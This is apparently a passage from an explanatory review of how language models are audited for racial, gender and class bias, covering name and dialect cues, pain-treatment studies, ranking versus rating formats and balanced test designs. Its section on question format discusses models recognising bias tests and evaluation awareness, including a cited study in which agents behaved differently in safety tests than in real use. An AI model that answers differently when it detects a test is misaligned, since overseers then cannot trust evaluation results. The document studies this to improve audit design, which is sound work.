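- **Names.** A line such as "User name is Tyrone" came before the question. The names came from three published lists, with 100 Black and 100 White names from each.
- **Dialect.** GPT-5 nano translated the question into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the results.
- **Dialogue history.** An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White American came before the question. These came from two collections.
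- **Explicit labels.** A line stated, for example, that the user was a Black man.

To see whether two cues had the same effect, the researchers first calculated how far each cue shifted the answer to each question. Here is the calculation for three invented questions about seeing a doctor, with the share of "yes" answers:

| Question | No cue | Black name | Shift | Dialect | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
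| Headache | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Rash | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Cough | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The average shifts are similar, +0.05 for the name and +0.03 for dialect. But the name raises the answers on headaches and coughs, while dialect does most for rashes, so the correlation between the two columns of shifts is about −0.76. Tonneau and colleagues calculated such correlations over thousands of questions for each model and then averaged across the models:

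| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| The two collections of dialogue histories | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Dialogue history and other kinds of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |
| Black and White versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

In the first row, two lists of Black names shift the answers in almost the same way, but in the last row, so do Black names and White names. The models were mostly reacting to having a name in the prompt, whichever race it suggested. On average, the kind of cue affected the answers more than the group it signalled.

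The calculation probably creates some of the agreement. Every shift is measured from the same no-cue answer, which two of the models gave three times and GPT-5.2 only once. If that answer is low by chance, every cue seems to raise it. Random errors in the answers with names largely average out over 100 names, so two lists could correlate at nearly 1 even if names had no effect. Dialect had only one translation of each question, so less of its own noise averaged out, and this lowers its correlations. The 0.49 figure therefore overstates how differently the models respond to dialect.

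The comparison between Black and White users avoids most of this difficulty. For each combination of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. In eight of the nine combinations, at least one pair of cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers than White users with some cues and less favourable answers with others.

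"At least one pair" is a lenient standard when there are so many pairs to compare, and the ratios for names and dialogue histories were mostly close to 1. It is more useful to know that a tester who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time. But the majority is not necessarily right, because three similar lists of names could form a majority against dialect. The dialect comparison also sets Black dialect against the original question in standard English, which people of every race write, rather than against a White dialect.

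The results disagree partly because models often missed the cue. When asked to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option, Llama and GPT-5.2 recognised about 99% of the explicit labels. GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list, and every model did so for less than 2% of the dialogue histories. A null result from a name-based audit may therefore mean only that the model did not connect the name with a race. Gaebler and colleagues checked this and found that their models usually identified the intended race more than 90% of the time, but they used full names chosen to be distinctive.

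A cue can also affect a model's answers without leading it to guess the speaker's race. OLMo2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 in the three tasks. It may have been responding to the grammar or the informal tone. The gap is still a problem for people who write this way, but telling the model to ignore race might not fix it.

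Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six cues in seven models and found that the cues were highly correlated. They correlated average answers, while Tonneau and colleagues used a stricter test and correlated the shifts in answers. If doctors' visits get about 80% "yes" answers and benefit claims about 30% under every cue, the averages will correlate strongly even if each cue shifts them differently. Weeber and colleagues agree that the choice of cue can change the conclusion about bias, and they found stronger bias when cues were more explicit. A tester should therefore report each cue separately and give most weight to those the real system will receive, such as a name for a hiring tool or the user's writing style for a chatbot.

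### Pain treatment in six model families

Doctors in the United States treat pain less fully in Black patients than in White ones, and a model that learned from medical records and textbooks might do the same. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested for this in models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families and a few others. Earlier researchers had found racial differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3 using a set of cases called Q-Pain. Young and Matthews reused its 50 main cases, which a clinician had written, and added six of their own.

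Each case appeared in eight versions, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and either stated the patient's identity or signalled it with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. In a pilot, the cases had included the patient's own rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Copying would hide any bias, so the researchers removed the patient's rating from the main experiments.

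A November 2026 study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. It compared each patient with a White man in the same case, for a total of 1,386 comparisons. No difference remained statistically significant after a correction for the whole study. A more lenient correction within each model left six significant differences, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often. The largest differences were 0.17 points in the pain rating and 10 percentage points in opioid offers.

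The pain ratings provide strong evidence of equal treatment. In the Q-Pain cases, the data ruled out any difference larger than about a quarter of a point, and patients generally notice a change of about two points. Changing the patient's identity changed the answers only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt with a new random seed.

The evidence on opioids is weaker. In one study of emergency departments that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain received an opioid. The audit ruled out gaps of more than 10 percentage points in all but nine of its 238 comparisons of opioid offers. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered an opioid to at least 95% of the White men, which made a preference hard to detect. The researchers did not register their plan in advance, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

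Results from one of the four models in the first experiment show why a single name per group is not enough. Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one of the two White male names. It rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

The recommended dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. For a White man, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. A hospital that checked only for racial gaps could approve either model.

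### Names also signal class and origin

Names lack information equivalence, in the sense used earlier, because they rarely suggest race alone. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of María Quispe, a name that in Chile suggests both an ethnicity and a social position. Similarly, an employer who rejects an applicant named Lakisha may be reacting to her race, to a guess that she grew up poor, or to both.

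Bertrand and Mullainathan tested whether employers were reacting to class rather than race by comparing names within each race. If they were, names more common among the children of less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks. The researchers found no clear sign of this, though with nine names for each combination of race and sex, they could have missed a moderate effect.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested the effect of class by giving eight models Chilean surnames that were either common or typical of the elite. When forced to guess, seven models clearly linked the elite surnames with more prestigious schools and universities, and for Gemini 3.6 Flash the difference was 62 percentage points. But when the models judged otherwise identical applications, the surname made almost no difference. For five of the eight, including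 Gemini, the data ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. So a model that associates a surname with class does not necessarily judge applications differently because of it, at least when the application contains plenty of other evidence.

The objection is serious for a claim that race itself caused a gap, but it matters less for a test of invariance, because an applicant's supposed class is no better a reason for rejection than race. Salinas and colleagues take this narrower view and describe their results as effects of names. Such effects could be evidence of what American law calls *disparate impact*, in which a policy harms one group more than another without a good justification.

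### Unequal spread around a cut-off

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a statistical objection in 1993. An employer has to guess at qualities that a résumé doesn't show. Suppose employers believe that two groups have the same qualities on average but that group A varies more. They hire anyone whose total quality they expect to exceed 80, and the audit gives every applicant a résumé worth 70. If the unseen part has a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 5 in group B, the chances of exceeding 80 are:

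| Value of the résumé | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 16% | 2% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 84% | 98% |

The audit seems to show discrimination against group B when the résumés are weak and against group A when they are strong, even though the employer rates both groups equally on average. A difference in spread between the groups can also hide a real preference by shifting the results in the opposite direction.

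In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), David Neumark proposed a solution that requires résumés of different quality. If a better résumé raises one group's callback rate less steeply, employers are probably less certain about that group, and the ratio of the two slopes gives the ratio of the two spreads. Researchers can then separate the effect of spread from that of a lower average rating. The method works only if employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. Neumark applied it to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data and still found evidence of discrimination.

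Testing a model is easier because the tester can see its scores as well as its decisions. The tester can compare each group's average and spread and try several cut-offs, as An, Huang and colleagues did with six between 60 and 85. Gaebler and colleagues found that the cut-off can matter in practice. When GPT-3.5 rated the original applications, with names unchanged, Black candidates were more likely than White candidates to get a 5 but less likely to get at least a 4. These estimates were imprecise, and real differences between the candidates could explain the pattern.

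A gap caused by a difference in spread still affects applicants. If a model's scores vary less for group B and the cut-off is high, fewer people from group B get an interview. A good audit therefore reports both the difference in average scores and the difference in decisions at the cut-off the employer will use.

### Whether a swap can isolate race

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to an assumption that audits seem to make, that someone's race could change while everything else about them stayed the same. Her 2019 article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* takes its title from a comedy sketch with a similar premise, in which Murphy uses make-up to pass as a White man and finds that shops and banks now give him things for free. She argues that race is a social category made up of the meanings and relationships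 that a society attaches to people, so a tester who holds all of those fixed has no race left to vary.

Gaebler and colleagues replaced the colleges in their applications, partly because a historically Black college would have revealed a candidate's race. They also removed candidates' references to their ethnic background. But attending a historically Black college may be part of what it means to be Black in the United States, and a model that penalizes candidates for it may be discriminating. The audit would not detect this because the researchers had treated the college as separate from race.

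Audits can show that a name changed a decision even if they do not isolate race. Such a change is a failure of invariance, since a name is no guide to how well someone will teach. Gemma 3's slightly lower pain ratings for Greg Baker than for Todd Walsh are also a failure of invariance, but nobody would call them racial discrimination. To explain why the same difference between Greg and Jamal would be worse, we have to refer to the history and social meaning of race, as Kohler-Hausmann says. Audits are still useful if she is right, but we cannot tell from their numbers alone what counts as discrimination.

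Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer race and gender accurately after the researchers had removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs. An audit that finds no effect from changing names therefore doesn't rule out bias, because a model could ignore names and still penalise people for other characteristics associated with their group.

### When identity is a relevant fact

Sometimes a model should respond to who the person is. The 70 decisions Tamkin and colleagues tested included military enlistment and organ transplants, where a lower chance of a "yes" for a 90-year-old is not obviously unfair. Averaging these with decisions about refunds and credit cards makes the overall effect of age hard to interpret.

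In many medical cases, a model's answer should change with the patient's demographics. A doctor who sees a 25-year-old with severe abdominal pain should consider pregnancy if the patient is a woman, and a model that listed the same possible causes for a man would be wrong. Whether a trait is relevant can also depend on the question. Sickle cell disease is much more common in people with African ancestry, so ancestry can help with the diagnosis. But one of Young and Matthews's cases was a patient already known to be having a sickle cell crisis, and ancestry doesn't help in judging how much pain that patient is in.

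Race is often a poor substitute for the biological fact that matters, and medical opinion about using it can change. American kidney specialists used to adjust a standard test of kidney function for Black patients, but in 2021 they recommended dropping the adjustment. A model trained on older textbooks might still apply it. Young and Matthews describe research in which commercial models from 2023 repeated several discredited beliefs about race and the body.

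Tonneau and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out questions where identity mattered. A tester can also include a few such questions to check that the model uses the patient's identity at all. If it fails to consider pregnancy in the woman with abdominal pain, its equal treatment of men and women with broken legs may only mean that it wasn't using information about who the patient was.

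## Question format and models that recognise the test

Suppose a tester asks a model to rank four job applications that are identical except for the names: Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. Most people would guess that this is a test for racial bias, and a model trained on articles about such tests may react to the resemblance. If it ranks all four equally, we can't tell whether it treats applicants equally in ordinary use or only when the comparison is this obvious.

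Psychologists have long had this problem with people. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to its subjects. These include rumours about the research, the look of the laboratory and the procedure itself. For example, someone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will realise that the experimenter expects a change.

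Orne argued that volunteers want to be "good subjects" whose answers are useful to science, so they try to work out the hypothesis and tend to confirm it, largely without realising. In one experiment, two groups each spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room. One group had a red "panic button", while the other had no button and was told it was only the control group for a study of sensory deprivation. Neither group was deprived of anything, but 13 of 14 measures differed in the direction Orne had predicted the panic button and other trappings of such studies would produce. Only six of the differences were significant, even by a lenient standard.

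Orne also suspected that a hint works best when it is not too obvious. People who see exactly what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they bias their answers the other way.

### Telling people the hypothesis

Later evidence from online surveys is more reassuring. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. One asked respondents whether to interview a job applicant with a typically Black or White name. The researchers told some respondents the hypothesis in advance, then compared the size of the experimental effect in this group with that in the rest. Knowing the hypothesis made no detectable difference on average, even when the researchers offered people 25 cents to confirm it. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review of the evidence from economics by De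 Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, similarly concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

But many of the respondents who were told the hypothesis did not absorb it. In the first two surveys, stating it raised the share who could later pick it from a list by only 10 to 22 percentage points. If it raised the share by 20 points, and only the people who had learned the hypothesis this way changed their answers, a shift of 0.20 among them would move the group's average by 0.04. The study is good evidence that revealing a hypothesis does little harm in an online survey, but weaker evidence about how an attentive person would react.

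Mummolo and Peterson think inattention may partly explain their result, but a language model is unlikely to miss a sentence in a short prompt. A brief statement of the user's preference can shift a model's choices considerably, as we saw earlier.

Training is a more important difference. A model's training data probably includes many published bias tests, along with discussions of how a fair person would answer them, and its developers may have trained it further to avoid discriminatory answers. A prompt that resembles a bias test could therefore produce an even-handed answer even if the model isn't guessing the researchers' hypothesis or trying to help them. This is closer to *social desirability bias*, the tendency to give answers that look good. Mummolo and Peterson treat this bias as a separate problem, so their result does not rule it out, even in people.

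### Prompts that resemble a gender-bias test

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, looked for this kind of reaction in six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. Their prompts mentioned a physical feature, such as long hair or a moustache, and they measured how likely the model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. For example, one version asked for the "word" that comes to mind on hearing the feature, and another for the "gendered pronoun".

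To measure the effect of a change in the prompt, they added up the absolute changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the total. Here is an invented example:

| | He | She | They |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without gender | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Prompt that mentions gender | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Absolute change | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Half of the total is 0.30, which means 30% of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another. In the real experiment, mentioning gender moved roughly 60% of the probability for most models, though much less for Llama. Giving an instruction generally had a smaller effect. With both changes, the models used "he" less and "they" more.

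When asked for a gendered pronoun instead of a word, the models moved toward "they", although the most literal answer is "he" or "she". Some change is reasonable because the questions differ, but a shift in this direction fits the idea that the models had learned to give neutral answers when someone raises the subject of gender. When Gao and Kreiss rewrote the prompts of two published gender-bias tests to make gender more prominent, the measured bias also changed and sometimes reversed.

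Gao and Kreiss compare their result with image classifiers that learned to identify birds partly by whether the background was water or land. A model can similarly associate certain kinds of prompt with neutral pronouns without recognising the test. Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that the models knew they were being tested.

### Knowing about a test and guessing its purpose

*Evaluation awareness* is the stronger claim that a model recognises when it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran cite Needham and colleagues (2025), who found that models often do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account.

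However, recognising a test does not necessarily change how a model behaves in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The models worked as *agents*, carrying out long tasks on their own, and had to decide what to do when they met a warning or restriction. All six did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what most people worry about. The gaps were largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

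Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the true objective and naming a false one both changed the success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. This fits Orne's account, in which subjects respond to what they think the hypothesis is.

Safety tests for agents are very different from bias audits, so these results may not carry over. But they suggest that a tester should worry less about whether a prompt looks artificial and more about whether it reveals the comparison. For example, a prompt with four applications that differ only in the applicant's name reveals it completely.

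### Rating, ranking and dividing money

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested how much the format of an audit affects the result. Lukk wrote 15 stories about people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. Each story had five versions that gave different reasons for the person's need, and each version appeared with names signalling four races and two genders. This made 600 appeals (15 × 5 × 4 × 2).

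Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5. They also ranked groups of two to five appeals and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group. The ratings favoured minorities slightly, but the rankings did not:

| Compared with White claimants | Rating, one at a time | Ranking, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 points | No clear difference |
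| Hispanic | +0.06 points | 0.04 places lower, but possibly chance |
| Asian | +0.05 points | 0.07 places lower |

These effects are tiny. The largest rating advantage is equivalent to nine in every hundred Black claimants getting one extra point. The penalty for Asian claimants amounts to an Asian and a White claimant swapping adjacent places in one out of every 30 lists. The direction of the effect clearly reversed only for Asian claimants.

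Lukk suggests that differences in format explain why earlier audits disagreed about which groups models favour. Format may be part of the explanation, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that audits which showed candidates one at a time also disagreed with each other. The models also never rated several appeals in the same prompt, so the reversal between rating and ranking could come from the different question or from seeing the claimants together.

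Dividing money produced a more striking result. In the *transparent* prompts, the appeals were identical except for the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception and split the money equally in only about a third of the prompts that varied race. In the *disguised* prompts, each name came with a different story. The typical model then split the money equally in 2% of the prompts that varied race, and the gaps between groups were larger:

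| Average gap, ignoring direction | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Race | $36 | $121 |
| Gender | $25 | $102 |

The reason for a claimant's need mattered far more than the name. On average, people with an outside cause, such as being laid off, got $469 more than people who had made a poor choice, such as quitting a job. Those who had made a poor choice got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Claimants who had started treatment or taken similar steps got $795 more on average, or about $590 more across the other 13 models when Grok, which gave them $3,508 more, is excluded.

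These amounts depend on the instructions. In a smaller set of disguised prompts, the typical model gave people whose hardship had an outside cause $165 more than people who had made a poor choice. The difference rose to $280 when the prompt asked who would benefit most, and to $381 when it asked who was most deserving. Lukk does not treat any of these differences as correct. They match the way people tend to judge claimants, but someone who thinks aid should depend only on need would object to a model that penalises people for their mistakes.

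### How balanced squares hide the comparison

If every name comes with a different story, a claimant may get more money because of the story. Lukk solves this with a *Graeco-Latin square*, which spreads the races and stories evenly over a set of prompts. One such square looks like this:

| Prompt | Listed first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
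| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Each prompt gives every person a different story, but over the four prompts, each race appears once with every story and once in every position. If story 2 is moving enough to earn an extra $500, each race receives that bonus once, so it does not affect the difference between their averages. The same is true of a bonus for appearing first.

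The square doesn't cancel interactions, for the same reason that a balanced fraction of Maya's cases could not separate them. Suppose story 2 gets its bonus only when it comes first. In this square, the whole bonus then goes to the Asian claimant, so the model seems to favour Asian people. Lukk shuffled the races and stories separately for medical, rent and education appeals, which should partly cancel such effects, but three arrangements are too few to remove them entirely.

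### Whether noise could explain the larger gap

Lukk calculated the $121 figure by averaging the size of each model's racial gap, regardless of which group the model favoured. As with the absolute changes and flip rates discussed earlier, chance alone can push this average above zero but never below it.

Each model saw each race in 120 disguised prompts. Suppose the amounts vary with a standard deviation of $500 for reasons that are unrelated to race and that the square does not cancel. A model that ignored names would then typically show a racial gap of about $50. If the standard deviation were $1,000, the gap would be about $100, most of the reported $121. The transparent prompts have hardly any of this noise, because a model that always splits the money equally has a gap of zero. The larger variation in the disguised prompts could therefore explain part of the difference between $36 and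 $121, even if the models were no more biased there.

A placebo comparison between made-up groups of names from one race and gender would show how large a gap noise alone can produce. FairFund-Bench has no such prompts, but Lukk released all the models' responses, so anyone could estimate the noise without running new prompts. They could randomly swap the race labels within each set of four prompts, for example by counting the Asian claimants as White and the White claimants as Asian. Repeating this thousands of times and recalculating the gap each time would show how large it tends to be by chance.

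This objection does not apply to the differences between reasons for need, because Lukk averaged them with their signs. A chance advantage for one reason in one model would tend to cancel a chance disadvantage for the same reason in another.

### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in job applications, credit applications and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated single applications, made yes-or-no decisions about them and ranked groups of four, this time with ties allowed. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

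The names may still have had an effect. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage Lukk found. The lending estimate is three standard errors from zero, so it would have been clearly significant on its own. The difference in triage was only 0.003 points, and the yes-or-no decisions in hiring differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

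The rankings were less precise, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected more data for hiring after seeing the first results. With that data, they used an equivalence test to rule out a penalty for Black applicants as large as 0.067 places, the largest that Lukk had reported. They could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so a penalty of Lukk's size could exist in either.

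Even the hiring result is less direct evidence of a reversal than it looks. In FairFund-Bench, Lukk found a penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants but no clear ranking penalty for Black ones, and it was for Black applicants that Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out a penalty. An equally precise comparison between Asian and White applicants would test the reversal better.

The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names seemed to. Being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The difference could be due to chance, so the study does not show that order matters more. The balanced squares keep the first-place advantage from distorting the racial comparison, but an employer who lists applicants alphabetically would give the same people the advantage every time.

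### Ties over race and ties over hobbies

Lukk favours the explanation that models split the money equally because they detect a bias test, or react to its resemblance to tests in their training data, and give the socially approved answer. Lukk points out that the typical model split the money equally in only 3% of transparent prompts that varied the reason for need. This is a poor comparison because a model may treat drinking and a layoff as justifying different amounts. The fair comparison is with a difference that gives no reason to prefer anyone.

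Vohra and Ravikiran made that comparison by showing models four copies of one application that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, under names of the same race and gender. The models tied all four candidates every time, as they did when the names differed by race, so the ties need not come from special caution about race. Equal applications should get equal ranks, and the instructions explicitly allowed ties.

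This still doesn't rule out recognition, because the hobby prompts also look like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models in a new conversation what a request had been for, the models described the hobby prompts as a test of fairness or bias as often as they did the race prompts. These prompts therefore can't show whether the models judged the candidates equal because they were equal or because the prompt looked like a test.

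A tester could separate them by writing the same qualifications in four different styles, with different employers of similar standing. The applications would be about equally good without being obvious copies. If a model still ranked the four candidates equally, that would suggest it ties people because their applications are equal. If it ranked them differently, the tester could use a balanced square to check whether the order depended on race.

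### Why recognition was 70% or 2%

Vohra and Ravikiran asked about a request's purpose in two ways. One version offered five options, including routine processing and "a test of fairness or demographic bias". The other let the model answer in its own words. The results were very different:

| What the model had seen | Chose "fairness test" from the list | Described it as one unprompted |
|---|---|---|
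| Identical applications, names of four races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of four races (disguised) | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names of one race (placebo) | 74% | 5% |
| One application | about 50% | 0% |

The 70% evidently arose because offering the fairness option suggested the answer. The placebo prompts in the fourth row contained no racial comparison, yet the models chose that option slightly more often for them than for the real disguised audit. Orne likewise advised researchers interviewing people to begin with an open question about what the experiment was for and to ask about specific hypotheses only much later.

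The unprompted figure could be too low. "Ranking job applicants" is an accurate description of the request, so a model might give it even if it had some sign that this was a test. Vohra and Ravikiran also scored the open answers by searching for keywords, and nobody checked the scoring independently. They treat 2% as a lower limit and 70% as an upper one. Both figures describe what a model writes about a request afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its ranking at the time. But the drop from 89% for identical applications to 2% for the disguised ones is strong evidence that varying the applications hides the purpose of the audit.

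### What the two studies establish together

Both studies found that transparent audits are weak tests. When a model can tie identical applications or split money equally among identical appeals, it nearly always does, so the result gives little information about how it would treat applicants who differ in other ways. In both studies, names had small effects in the models and tasks tested, compared with the effect of a claimant's circumstances in FairFund-Bench.

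They do not settle whether the reversal between rating and ranking is real. Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original appeals on their own five models and got results in the same directions:

| Lukk's aid appeals | Lukk's 14 models | Vohra and Ravikiran's five models |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of Black claimants, compared with White | +0.090 points | +0.193 (interval −0.133 to 0.544) |
| Ranking of Asian claimants, compared with White | −0.067 places | −0.064 (interval −0.173 to 0.044) |

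Both new intervals include zero, so this is only weak support. If the reversal is real, it could depend on something about charity appeals that job and credit applications lack. The two studies also used different models and instructions, which could explain it too.

Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that some of the reversal may come from Lukk's rule that every claimant must have a different rank, because a model that considers four identical appeals equal has to order them arbitrarily. Lukk's data count against this as a complete explanation. The Asian penalty was larger in the disguised prompts (0.075 places) than in the transparent ones (0.050), even though the disguised appeals differed and the models hardly ever tried to tie them.

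The size of the disguised gap in dollars is also unsettled, because Vohra and Ravikiran did not ask models to divide money. A proper test would have the same models divide money both among charity claimants and among applicants for, say, small-business grants. One condition would use names associated with different races and another would use placebo groups, so that the tester could compare the whole distribution of gaps and correct accurately for chance. If the racial gaps were no larger than the placebo gaps, most of the $121 would probably be noise.
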